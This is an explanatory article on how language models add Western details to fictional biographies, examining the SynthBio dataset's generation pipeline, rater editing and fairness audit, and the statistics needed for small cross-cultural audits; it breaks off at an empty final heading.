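# Western overrepresentation in language-model descriptions of people, and the audits that detect it

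## What does it mean for descriptions of people to be too Western?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a plausible life story for a fictional person. The people they invent often have Western nationalities, degrees, employers and prizes, sometimes even when the instructions place the person elsewhere. In *SynthBio*, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) reported an early case from their own data, a collection of fictional biographies drafted by a language model and edited by paid workers. One fictional person, Seung Ki Ahn, has Korean nationality, but his biography says he served in the US military.

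A Korean citizen can serve in the US military, which enlists foreign citizens who hold permanent residence. Yuan and colleagues regard such details as innocuous individually, but were bothered by how often they came up. "Too Western" is therefore a complaint about frequency, and it means little unless someone specifies how often such details should appear.

### How a model writes a biography

A language model writes by continuing a text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps, which Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, write in a form equivalent to this:

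P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × … × P(word T | words 1 to T−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Nothing in the formula refers to a person or to the truth. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model to predict large amounts of existing text. If a university often followed "she took her doctorate at" in that text, the model gives it a high probability after those words.

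Suppose, with invented numbers, that Harvard has a probability of 10% at that point and the University of Nairobi 0.1%. If the software samples, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, Harvard appears a hundred times as often as Nairobi. If it always picks the most likely word, and that word is Harvard, then Harvard appears every time and Nairobi never does, so the output is more skewed than the probabilities.

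The prompt, the text that the model has to continue, shifts all of these probabilities. For biographies, it often contains an infobox, the panel beside a Wikipedia article that lists facts such as name, birthplace, nationality, alma mater and awards. It may also contain few-shot examples, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. If the prompt contains three infoboxes, each followed by a finished biography, and ends with a fourth infobox, the most likely continuation is a fourth biography in the same style. The model can also imitate anything else the three examples have in common.

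Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio, the standard dataset for turning infoboxes into text. It contains all 728,321 biographies in the September 2015 English Wikipedia that had an infobox and were listed by WikiProject Biography, a group of volunteer editors. Their model wrote only an article's first sentence, while later work uses more of the opening text. On average, an infobox has about 53 words and a first sentence has 26, fewer than ten of which also appear in the infobox. Much of the rest is grammar, but some of it is information that the infobox lacks, so a model trained on these pairs can learn to add details that aren't in its input.

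In one of Lebret and colleagues' test cases, the infobox for Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist, plant pathologist, computer scientist and mycologist, did not directly state an occupation. One version of the model could use the infobox only through the words it had already written, and it described him as an Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton. Lebret and colleagues explain that the model had defaulted to the most common occupation in Wikipedia for someone who has died. When the model could use the whole infobox, including its words, it described him as a British computer scientist. They also note that their training procedure penalised a wrong nationality no more heavily than a wrong "a" or "the".

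Today's models write much better than that one, but they still have to fill in any detail that the text needs and the prompt doesn't specify.

Yuan and colleagues made SynthBio because WikiBio had become a poor test. WikiBio's biographies often contain facts missing from the infobox, and large models have memorised some of the real people in it. Given three sample biographies and the name of the strongman Bill Kazmaier, one model produced accurate facts about his career without an infobox. WikiBio's people are also heavily male and North American. In its test set, 59% of biographies mostly use "he" and 12% mostly use "she". SynthBio's people are fictional, which removes most of the memorisation problem and allowed Yuan and colleagues to set gender and nationality themselves.

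### Defaults and mismatches

Specifying a person's nationality does not determine the rest of their biography. "The model makes people Western" can describe two separate faults, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A *default* is what a model picks most often when the prompt leaves an attribute open, such as the nationality it usually gives a chemist when asked for a biography that doesn't specify one. A *mismatch* is a Western detail attached to a person whose non-Western nationality is already fixed, with nothing in the description to explain it. In the notation above, a default concerns P(Western nationality | nationality left open), and a mismatch concerns P(unexplained Western detail | nationality is Korean). A model could have either problem, both or neither.

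A Western default and a mismatch can occur separately. One model, asked for a chemist, might nearly always describe an American from Ohio with a doctorate from MIT. Asked for a Ghanaian chemist, it describes a woman from Kumasi who studied at the University of Ghana and works for a laboratory in Accra. This model has a strong Western default but no mismatch. A second model, asked for a chemist, might spread its answers over Ghana, Brazil, Vietnam and Poland roughly in proportion to world population. Its default is fine, but there is a clear mismatch in its Ghanaian chemist, who is a retired US Army officer even though her biography says she has never left Kumasi.

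Seung Ki Ahn is a mismatch. SynthBio samples nationalities from lists, so nationality is a *controlled attribute*, and the model could not make him American. It could still fill in much of the rest of his life. Attributes that the model supplies, such as a university or an award, are *model-filled*. Writing a nationality into the prompt removes a default in nationality almost by construction, but defaults can remain in the model-filled attributes.

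Applying the condition "with nothing in the description to explain it" takes judgement. If a biography mentions that its subject emigrated at twenty, that explains service in the US military. A foreign degree is harder to classify, because people often study abroad and a short biography may leave out the move. Two careful readers could therefore reach different totals for the same set of biographies.

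### Too Western compared with what?

Whether a dataset has too many Westerners depends on the *reference distribution*, meaning the shares against which someone compares it. Suppose 40% of the people in a dataset are Western. Roughly a tenth of the world's population lives in the West, so the dataset has about four times too many Westerners relative to world population. But Yuan and colleagues note that most biographies on English Wikipedia are of Americans and Europeans, and compared with those, the same 40% could well look like an improvement. According to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the usual reference in work on image collections is the uniform distribution, in which every group gets an equal share. If the groups were countries, a dataset would need as many Andorrans as Indians to match it.

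Judging whether mismatches are too common also requires a reference. A reader can notice that one Korean in the US military is odd without any figures, but to say there are too many such people, the reader has to know roughly what share of real Koreans serve there, or what share of real Turkish novelists studied at Yale. Those figures are much harder to find than national populations.

The comparison can be misleading even when the reference figure is good. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 very short stories that five older models wrote from prompts about Americans. In half of the prompts, no character had power over another. For the stories from those prompts, the paper compares the 14.3% of the US population that is foreign-born with the 1.8% of stories that portray immigrants.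 But the 1.8% is 210 of the 11,830 stories that mention another country, usually for its food, its language or as a place to travel. Of all 250,000 or so stories from those prompts, fewer than 0.1% portray immigrants.

That makes the gap look far worse, but 14.3% is a doubtful target, because a hundred-word story about an American doctor working an overtime shift gives a writer little reason to mention where anyone was born. The finding that characters with foreign nationalities rarely appear in these stories still holds. But nobody knows in what share of such stories a fair-minded human writer would mention nationality, so we can't tell how far short these fall.

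"Western" also has no fixed meaning. Yuan and colleagues use the word without defining it. Nguyen and colleagues instead divide countries into a "Global Majority", the 135 members of the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations), and a "Global Minority", all the rest. This puts Russia, Ukraine and Japan in the same group as the United States. Few people would call a degree from Moscow a Western detail, so counts of "Global Minority" details and counts of Western details are not interchangeable. Below, "Western" means Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, unless a study defines it differently.

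### What harm an invented person can do

Researchers call it an *allocational harm* when an unfair system deprives someone of a job, a loan or a flat. A *representational harm* occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, in demeaning terms, or not at all. Katzman and colleagues stress that this harm is to the group's standing in society rather than to any one person, so a portrait of nobody in particular, such as Seung Ki Ahn's, can contribute to it even though no Korean lost a job because of it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) counts both over-exposure and under-exposure of a group as harms.

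In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to tighten the usual loose definitions of representational harm by separating what a system does from its effect in the world. Their account of erasure includes treating groups as more alike than they are, in a way that takes power or standing from some of them. A long run of biographies in which Koreans, Turks and Kenyans all pass through American institutions might qualify, but it counts as a harm only if it helps entrench a ranking that gives some groups more status or opportunity than others. Counting Western details measures only the system's output, so showing that the output has this effect takes a separate argument.

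Pushing the count of mismatches to zero also risks stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping as a claim that members of a group share some trait that marks them as genuine members, and the trait can be flattering or neutral. A model that gave every Korean a Korean degree, a Korean employer and a life spent entirely in Korea would produce no mismatches, but it would be close to stereotyping Koreans. Katzman and colleagues found a similar tension in image tagging, where a remedy for one representational harm can work against the remedy for another.

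### Where invented people end up

How much this matters depends on what the descriptions are for. SynthBio is used for evaluation, where researchers give a model its infoboxes and score the biographies the model writes. If many of the dataset's non-Western people have largely American careers, a model can do well on "Korean" biographies without handling much Korean material, and the balance of nationalities will make the test look broader than it is.

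Researchers and companies also prompt models to answer survey questions as imaginary people, each described in a short profile called a persona. These simulated respondents are known as "silicon samples". Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this on the US population with about a million personas and six openly available models. They started from profiles that matched census data on age, sex, race and state, then let the models add income and occupation, then politics and leisure, and finally free-form descriptions. The more the models filled in, the further the simulated opinions drifted from real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, where the same Llama model generated both the personas and their votes, every state went Democratic. The study doesn't measure Western skew, since the drift was political and all the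 personas lived in the United States. But it shows that a sample can match the census on the controlled attributes and still give badly wrong results because of the attributes the model filled in.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used invented people to train staff. In a pilot it announced in March 2024, new asylum and refugee officers typed interview questions and a model answered as a refugee applicant, according to Washington Technology's *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech* (2024). Real interviews last about three hours, and experienced officers had previously left their normal work to play the refugees. Michael Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, said he wanted the model to hallucinate and be a little inaccurate, because real interviews often go through an interpreter and things get lost.

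That argument is sensible for random errors, but not for a consistent lean in one direction. A trainee who sees occasional garbled dates learns to be patient with them, but one who meets a hundred applicants whose lives all follow an American pattern may come to find real applicants strange. Nguyen and colleagues fear that generated stories of this sort will misrepresent refugees' lives and feed ideas about which immigrants are "worthy". They did not test the department's tool, so it is unknown whether its simulated applicants had any Western lean. The department declared the pilot a success that October. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reported positive reviews from the officers who used the training, but new officers are poorly placed to judge whether a simulated refugee resembles a real one.

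## How did Western details get into SynthBio?

Most of the Western details in SynthBio probably came from the language model that filled in the infoboxes. The people who checked the infoboxes were told to catch impossible dates and untidy formatting, but apparently not universities that were unlikely for the person described. When they later edited the biographies, they had to keep each one consistent with its infobox, so an American degree in the infobox usually stayed. Yuan and colleagues didn't count Western details at each stage, so this explanation is based on how their pipeline worked and the few records they published.

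### Filling in the infoboxes

SynthBio covers eight types of people: musical artists, sportspeople, scientists, writers, artists, mountaineers, spies and theologians. Yuan and colleagues planned 2,800 infoboxes, 350 for each type. Their pipeline began by randomly drawing each person's gender (male, female or non-binary, with equal chances), birth date (between 1850 and 2000) and nationality.

For each type of person, the code picked five countries at random, without regard to population, and drew nationalities from that list. The dataset therefore has at most 40 sampled nationalities, with about 70 planned people for each pairing of type and country. The paper prints four sample records, all with a writer's set of attributes, for people who are Turkish, Andorran, Costa Rican and German. Andorra was evidently one of the five countries for writers, so the pipeline had to produce about 70 writers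 from a country of under 100,000 people.

A language model supplied nearly everything else. It had 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its makers had trained it further on conversations, so Yuan and colleagues framed their requests as a conversation. They asked for a fictional person's name, then for a birthplace, a death date and a place of death. They then asked for the other attributes two or three at a time, adding each answer to the prompt before the next question. Every fictional person got parents, a partner and children. Other attributes depended on the type of person. For example, a writer has an alma mater, notable works and awards, while a spy has an agency and an allegiance. The average infobox had 21 attributes at this stage, including the three set by the code.

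The probability of an infobox is a product, like the probability of a sentence:

P(infobox) = P(name | …) × P(birthplace | name, …) × P(alma mater | name, birthplace, …) × …

The dots after each vertical bar stand for the rest of the conversation so far, so an early answer affects later ones. If the model gives a Turkish man a birthplace in Ohio, it becomes more likely to give him an American university a few questions later.

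Even a model that rarely gives an out-of-place Western detail could put one in many infoboxes, because each infobox has so many attributes. As an invented example, if each of ten attributes independently had a 5% chance of receiving such a detail, about 40% of infoboxes (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would contain at least one. In practice the answers influence each other, so the details would probably be concentrated in fewer infoboxes.

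### What the raters checked

Thirteen full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, all fluent in English, did the editing. Six of them edited the infoboxes, and the paper lists three criteria for that work.

The factual plausibility criterion ruled out people whose details broke physical laws or contradicted major historical events, such as someone who died before they were born or played the saxophone before its invention in the 1840s. Raters could keep invented people and towns, but not invented kinds of instrument. Appropriateness meant keeping entries short and following Wikipedia's conventions for each attribute. Formatting meant removing artifacts left over from generation.

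None of these criteria covers whether a university, an employer or a prize suits the person's nationality. "Appropriateness" concerned wording. For instance, one rater shortened a death date of "unknown - thought to have died in the 1970s" to "unknown". A Korean with a career in the US military passes because his details break no physical law and change no major event. The exact instructions, including how to settle edge cases, are in a supplement to the version that Yuan and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

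Raters edited 44% of the infoboxes and threw out 64. Only one rater saw each infobox, spending 154 seconds on it on average, or about seven seconds per attribute. That is long enough to notice a death date in 2054, one of the errors they corrected, but not to look up whether Turkish novelists tend to win a particular German prize.

The raters also made up some details. In one infobox, a rater changed the name of a person's mother from "none" to "Grace Madondo". Some of SynthBio's Western details could therefore have come from raters. Yuan and colleagues looked through a sample of the edits but did not count how many were of each kind.

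Another 137-billion-parameter model, trained on general web text, then wrote three biographies from each revised infobox. Eleven raters edited these under a different main rule, faithfulness, which meant that a biography could contain only what a reader could infer from the infobox. They deleted unsupported text, corrected small inaccuracies and added facts the draft had left out. They could discard any biography they couldn't fix within two minutes, and they discarded 43%.

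Yuan and colleagues report that raters edited 55% of all the draft biographies, including those later discarded. Of the 4,692 biographies that were kept, raters edited 4,555, or 97%. The average length fell from 234 words before editing to 112 in the final dataset. In one biography, a rater deleted a sentence about a multiple sclerosis diagnosis because the infobox didn't mention it.

Under the same rule, a rater should have deleted a Harvard degree that the biography model had added if it wasn't in the infobox. If the degree was in the infobox, the rater had to keep it, or add it if the draft had left it out. This is the main reason to think the Western details in the finished biographies came from the infoboxes.

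The quality scores could not reveal the problem either. Other raters scored samples from both datasets, giving SynthBio's biographies 3.75 out of 4 for faithfulness to their infoboxes, against 2.5 for WikiBio's. They also checked how many of the infobox's attributes each biography mentioned, and whether it read well. Repeating an implausible prize from the infobox would therefore raise a biography's coverage without lowering its faithfulness score.

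Discarding biographies also changed who was in the dataset. The raters approved 2,736 infoboxes, but the final version has only 2,249, presumably because the others had no usable biography. If raters had discarded drafts at random, about 8% of infoboxes would have lost all three of their drafts, but 18% were lost, so the bad drafts were probably concentrated on certain people. If the model wrote worse biographies of people from countries that appeared less in its training text, the dataset would have lost more people from those countries, but Yuan and colleagues don't give the losses by nationality.

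### What the audit found

Kendra Schultz, Mike Green and Qazi Rashid audited the dataset for fairness. They examined a small sample of biographies from a range of social and cultural identities and found too many Western institutions, awards and attributes throughout. Yuan and colleagues give neither the size of the sample nor a count of the Western details, which limits what the audit can prove. Their two examples are Seung Ki Ahn, the Korean in the US military, and Beata Gogia, an Olympic athlete who represents the United States but whose nationality, hometown and citizenship are all Georgian.

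Yuan and colleagues also report that SynthBio's people have birthplaces unrelated to their nationality more often than WikiBio's do. They give no figures for this, and it isn't specifically about the West, since a Kenyan born in Peru would count too. But WikiBio does provide a rough baseline for how often real people are born abroad. Birthplace was also one of the first things the dialogue model supplied, so an odd birthplace could make later answers odd too.

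The audit's other main finding was that some biographies switched between "they" and "he" or "she" for the same person, especially if the person was non-binary. Raters had specific instructions to fix this but still missed many errors. They were even less likely to catch an unsuitable university if nobody had asked them to look for one. Yuan and colleagues doubt that human revision can remove the subtler biases in generated text, but they argue strongly against skipping that revision.

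Yuan and colleagues also report that 5.1% of people in SynthBio have a PhD listed under "education", compared with 2% of the US population and an even smaller share of the world population. They present this as an unintended departure from the real world.

The comparison is poor because scientists, writers and theologians make up about three-eighths of SynthBio by design, but only a small share of the general population. Most modern scientists with a Wikipedia article probably have a doctorate, and SynthBio's template for scientists includes attributes for a thesis title and a doctoral advisor. A figure of 5.1% looks low for a dataset with this mix of occupations.

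The 5.1% figure for PhDs may be low because Yuan and colleagues looked at the "education" attribute, which their templates include only for musical artists, sportspeople and writers. Scientists and theologians have an "alma mater" attribute instead, so the count may miss most of the people who are most likely to hold a doctorate. The 5.1% comes to about 115 people. If they all belong to the three types with an "education" attribute, about 14% of the people in those types have a PhD.

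SynthBio may still have too many people with doctorates. All four writers in the printed records have a PhD, which seems a lot for writers. Checking this would mean comparing SynthBio's writers with published writers from the same countries and periods. Even an excess of doctorates would not show a Western skew, because universities outside the West, such as those in Ankara, also award PhDs.

### Reading the records

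Tacettin Güntekin is a Turkish professor and novelist, born in Istanbul in 1930. He studied at Yale and Oxford and has a PhD in Turkish literature. According to his infobox, he won the Geschwister-Scholl-Preis, a German book prize, in 1983, although he had died in 1972.

Some prizes are posthumous, so an award to a dead man doesn't always break the plausibility rule, but a careful rater would have questioned this one. His biography dates the award to 1963 instead, when he was alive, but the prize began in 1980. Either the biography model or a rater changed the year, and nobody changed the infobox to match.

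The two best-known novels attributed to the fictional Güntekin are real. Ahmet Hamdi Tanpınar wrote *Saatleri Ayarlama Enstitüsü*. Reşat Nuri Güntekin, who shares the fictional author's surname, wrote *Çalıkuşu*, which came out in 1922, before the fictional author's birth. The dialogue model presumably supplied both titles, so it had learned enough about Turkish literature to name two classics in Turkish. It still placed their supposed author at Yale and Oxford, so a lack of Turkish material can't be the whole explanation for the Western details in his biography.

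Alvaro Ochoa, a Costa Rican playwright and essayist, is a much milder case. He has a PhD in philosophy from the University of California, San Diego, but almost everything else about him is Costa Rican, including the places of his birth, death and burial. He won the Premio Nacional Aquileo J. Echeverría, a real Costa Rican prize. A Costa Rican born in 1944 could easily have taken a doctorate in California, so his record doesn't need correcting. It would be a problem if most of SynthBio's Costa Rican writers had American doctorates, but a single record can't show whether they do.

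Mari Rami, an Andorran novelist and philosopher, has the oddest birthplace, "Andorra, United States". Andorra lies between France and Spain, so Rami counts as Western and her record isn't a mismatch as defined above, but the reference to the United States still makes no sense. A district of Philadelphia is also called Andorra, but nothing else in the record suggests a connection to that city. She attended the University of Andorra, wrote in Catalan, Spanish and French, and won the Lletra d'Or, a real prize for books in Catalan.

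Rami's biography leaves out "United States" and gives her birthplace as Andorra. That improves the text but not the dataset, because a researcher who tests a model on SynthBio gives it the infobox, which still contains the error.

*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) took 640 test examples from SynthBio's biographies to check whether translation systems get people's gender right. One of the biographies describes Suzanne Abamu, a Congolese feminist theologian born in 1933 in the Republic of the Congo. She studied at the Sorbonne, died in Paris and is buried in Montparnasse cemetery.

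Abamu's Western details are easier to explain than Güntekin's German prize. France ruled her country until 1960, so Paris was an obvious place for a Congolese scholar of her generation to study, and someone who moves there as a student may well die there. A careful reader could decide that her record contains no mismatch. But a model that bases each answer on its previous ones could produce the same cluster of details after a single Western answer. Nobody can tell from one record whether the model reproduced colonial history or just repeated Paris because it had already chosen it. This uncertainty doesn't affect Robinson and colleagues' test, which depends on pronouns.

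The fourth writer in the printed records, Franz Beckmann, is German and was born, studied, died and was buried in Germany. His record contrasts with Güntekin's, but Yuan and colleagues chose which records to print, and four records are too few to establish a rate.

### The examples that people wrote

Both models worked from few-shot examples. For the biography model, Yuan and colleagues wrote examples about fictional people of the same type as the person it had to describe. Their appendix prints six of these, about three theologians and three sportspeople. All six people have non-Western nationalities, which looks like a deliberate attempt at diversity, but several lead rather Western lives.

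| Person | Nationality | University | Other Western details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Abdulhadi, theologian | Jordanian | American University of Beirut | Belongs to a tradition within the Presbyterian Church in America |
| Osborn Mobutu, theologian | Congolese | Yale | None |
| Wanisha Nurul Husna, theologian | Indonesian | Bandung Institute of Technology | None |
| Liu Wang, speed skater | Chinese | None given | Dies in Amsterdam |
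| Raaia Al Haji, cyclist | Qatari | Oxford | Competes for the United Kingdom, dies in England |
| Vinicio Silva, runner | Brazilian | University of Georgia | None |

Five of the six examples include a university, and in three of those five it is in the United States or Britain. One example also has Silva, born in 1963, graduating from the University of Georgia in 1972, at the age of nine, which is the kind of error that raters had to look for in the model's work.

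Yuan and colleagues included these few-shot examples in the final dataset, so a few of SynthBio's Western details came from a person rather than a model. The examples can't account for many of those details, though. If each of the eight types had three examples, the 24 examples made up about 1% of the infoboxes.

The examples may have mattered more for the pattern they set. If two out of three describe someone from outside the West with a degree from a famous Western university, another such person is a natural continuation. The same examples apparently preceded every biography of a given type, so one odd choice could have affected hundreds of drafts. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of generated biographies, avoids this by drawing three new human-written examples for each biography.

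This explanation is an untested inference, and it has a serious problem. The printed examples went to the biography model, and raters were supposed to delete anything that model added. The dialogue model, which supplied the universities and prizes, also had examples, as earlier turns in its conversation, but the paper doesn't print them. Those examples may have described the same fictional people as the printed ones, or different people.

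The published records don't settle whether the model copied Western details from the examples it was given. Suzanne Abamu has the same profession and nationality as Osborn Mobutu, and both studied at a famous Western university. That could reflect imitation, but it could also reflect training data about many Congolese intellectuals in Paris. Güntekin's universities, Yale and Oxford, both appear in the printed examples. But he is a writer, and those examples are for theologians and sportspeople, so the model probably wasn't given them when it wrote about him. Yuan and colleagues don't report running the pipeline with different examples, which would be the obvious way to test this.

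Beata Gogia's record looks the most like imitation. Gogia has a Georgian hometown and citizenship but competes for the United States, just as Raaia Al Haji has a Qatari hometown and citizenship but competes for the United Kingdom. The template for sportspeople makes this combination easy because "hometown", "citizenship" and "country" are separate attributes.

Another possible explanation for Gogia's record, also untested, is that "Georgian" can refer to the US state of Georgia as well as the country in the Caucasus. If the model associated the word with the state, the United States was the natural team for a Georgian athlete. Silva's degree from the University of Georgia might have encouraged this, if the dialogue model had his example in its prompt. If the model confused the two Georgias, Gogia's record would be weaker evidence of a general pull towards the West.

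The dataset is public, so anyone could check this. If Georgia was one of the five countries for sportspeople, the pipeline drafted about 70 Georgian athletes. If most of those still in the dataset compete for the United States, while athletes of other non-Western nationalities mostly compete for their own countries, confusion between the country and the US state would be the better explanation. If athletes from everywhere often compete for the United States or Britain, that explanation would be unnecessary.

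Changing Gogia's team to Georgia wouldn't necessarily make her record correct. According to Olympedia, a database of Olympic history, the International Olympic Committee didn't recognise Georgia's national committee until 1993. Before that, Georgians competed for the Soviet Union, and in 1992 for the Unified Team of former Soviet republics. SynthBio's birth dates start in 1850, so most of its Georgian athletes would have been too old to compete by 1993. For many of them, the Soviet Union would have been the plausible team.

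## What can a small cross-cultural audit show?

The audit of SynthBio shows that the dataset contains Western details that don't fit the people they describe, but not how common these details are or whether some nationalities get more of them than others. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many biographies the auditors read, how they picked them, what they counted as a Western detail, or how many such details they found. In the acknowledgements, they call the audit "thorough". That may be accurate if it means the auditors read each biography closely, but readers can't calculate a rate without the missing counts.

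A complaint about frequency needs a rate, because "too often" could mean three biographies in twenty or thirty in forty.

### Existence, frequency and comparison

One genuine mismatch proves that mismatches exist, regardless of how an auditor finds it. An auditor who suspects a problem can search the Korean records for the word "American" and stop at the first odd result, which is quicker than reading records at random. The example of Beata Gogia, the Georgian athlete who competes for the United States, would be enough to show that mismatches exist.

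To estimate how often mismatches occur, an auditor needs a random sample of records and the total number in it. If the search above finds ten Korean records and nine are mismatches, that doesn't make the mismatch rate for Koreans 90%, because the search skipped every record with nothing American in it. The SynthBio auditors read biographies from "a cross-section" of identities, apparently for variety, which helps an auditor find different kinds of problem. But unless they chose the biographies within each identity at random, readers can't assume that the rest of the dataset has problems at the same rate.

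To claim that the problem is worse for one group, an auditor needs to measure how often it occurs for each group in the same way. An auditor who knows Korea well and Costa Rica badly will catch a larger share of the mistakes about Koreans, so the dataset will seem worse for Koreans even if it isn't.

### What thirty biographies can show

Since the size of the SynthBio sample is unknown, take thirty biographies as an example, each about a different person and all chosen at random. If a share p of the dataset has a problem, each biography has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

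P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 10% of a model's biographies, an auditor who reads thirty of them has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance falls to 79% for a fault that appears in 5% of biographies and 26% for one that appears in 1%. A small audit is therefore a good way to find common faults. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 1% of biographies, the auditor would have to read about 300.

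An audit of thirty biographies that finds no problems can rule out only rates above 9.5%, by the usual 95% standard. If the true rate were 9.5%, all thirty would still be clean about one time in twenty. In a dataset of 2,249 people, 9.5% is more than 200 people. Dividing 3 by the number of records approximates the upper limit on the rate, and gives 10% here.

Now suppose the auditor finds six cases in thirty. The best estimate is 20%, but another thirty biographies could easily have contained three cases or nine. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson method suits small counts, and *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning, prints its formula, which is equivalent to this:

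(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For six cases in thirty, the interval is about 9.5% to 37%. The dataset's makers might add a warning to the documentation if one person in ten had a mismatch, and rebuild the infoboxes if one in three did, but this audit couldn't distinguish between those rates.

The choice of formula matters with a sample this small. Most textbooks start with a simpler one, p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly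 resamples the data, also fell short of its stated level. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to theirs at every size.

The textbook formula does worst when an auditor finds no cases. For zero cases in thirty, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved that the problem doesn't exist. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 11%. Its upper end is slightly above the 9.5% limit because the interval is two-sided.

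Some recent small evaluations of language models report this uncertainty. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 reasoning questions. It places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with a 95% lower confidence bound at the 86th. The small number of questions added about twice as much error to a single run's score as variation between runs did, so more runs wouldn't have helped much. *QuantEval* (2026), a set of financial tasks, uses Wilson intervals for a 60-item coding test and avoids ranking models that differ by only a few points.

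Comparing two groups takes even more data. Suppose the thirty people are fifteen East Asians and fifteen Latin Americans, with six mismatches among the East Asians and two among the Latin Americans. The rates are 40% and 13%. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, chance alone would distribute the eight mismatches at least this unevenly about 21% of the time (p ≈ 0.21), far above the usual 5% threshold.

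That result doesn't show that the two groups are alike. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is too cautious with small samples and recommend a Bayesian comparison. If every possible rate is equally likely at the start, these counts give a 94% probability that the East Asian rate is higher. Someone who already suspected a difference should take that seriously, but it's weak evidence for a published claim that the dataset treats East Asians worse.

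An auditor can work out beforehand how many records a comparison needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models. For two separate groups of people with true rates p₁ and p₂, the equivalent is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The auditor needs about 40 people in each group if the true rates are 40% and 13%, and about 200 if they are 20% and 10%.

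Estimating one overall rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 records in the worst case, when the true rate is 50%. That figure assumes an unlimited supply of records. SynthBio has only 2,249 infoboxes, so the sample covers a substantial share of them and about 330 are enough.

### When thirty biographies are not thirty observations

SynthBio has one to six biographies per infobox, with an average of 2.1. If an infobox contains an out-of-place German prize, every biography written from it will probably mention the prize. An auditor who reads the second and third biographies therefore learns almost nothing new about how common such prizes are.

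Suppose the thirty biographies describe only ten people, with three for each, and the six bad ones all belong to two of them. The auditor has then really found two cases in ten, and the Wilson interval for the true rate is about 6% to 51%.

Statisticians call such groups of related records clusters. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. His correction starts from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample:

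SE² (clustered) = SE² (simple) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

In a fairness audit, s is 1 for a biography with a mismatch and 0 for one without, s̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different biographies about the same person. When biographies of the same person tend to share faults, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In the example, it rises from 7.3 percentage points to 12.6, the same as for one biography each of ten people. Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test that repeated each question in many languages. On another reading test, the correction changed it by only 10%.

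The correction can still fail in a small audit. Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few records. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters directly worked well at every size they tried. SynthBio's auditors can avoid the problem more easily by sampling people instead of biographies and counting each person once. Sampling biographies would also give extra weight to people whose drafts survived editing.

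Counting people doesn't make every observation independent. SynthBio has at most 40 combinations of nationality and type of person, and everyone in a combination began with the same nationality and, apparently, the same examples in the prompt. If the model confused the country of Georgia with the US state, that one mistake could give dozens of Georgian athletes the wrong team.

A random sample of infoboxes gives a fair estimate of the mismatch rate in SynthBio as it exists. Estimating what the same method would produce with a new draw of countries is harder, because the 40 combinations are then the clusters, so reading another twenty infoboxes for Georgian athletes adds little. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on a sample from a larger dataset, reports intervals with a similar limit. They cover the error from sampling that dataset, given the answers the models have already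 produced, but not variation in future runs.

Clustered data can make weak findings look strong. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tests ways of predicting whether an AI agent will succeed at a task. Of 240 results for one family of methods, 91 were worse than chance. But when the paper computed intervals by resampling whole tasks, only 21 of the 240 intervals were entirely below chance.

An auditor who makes many comparisons may also find differences that are due to chance. Six regions make 15 pairs. If the regions were identical and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair differed significantly at the 5% level. The tests overlap, because each region appears in five pairs, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Comparing the eight types of people with one another would add 28 more pairs.

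Dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons limits false positives, but it requires many more records. With 15 pairs, a difference would have to reach p < 0.0033. An audit needs fewer records if it names one or two comparisons before anyone sees the data and treats the rest as leads for a later audit. *AMLworld-Compact* instead leaves its intervals unadjusted and warns readers that each one applies to a single comparison. That is acceptable if readers heed the warning and don't pick out the most striking result.

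### A repeat audit of SynthBio

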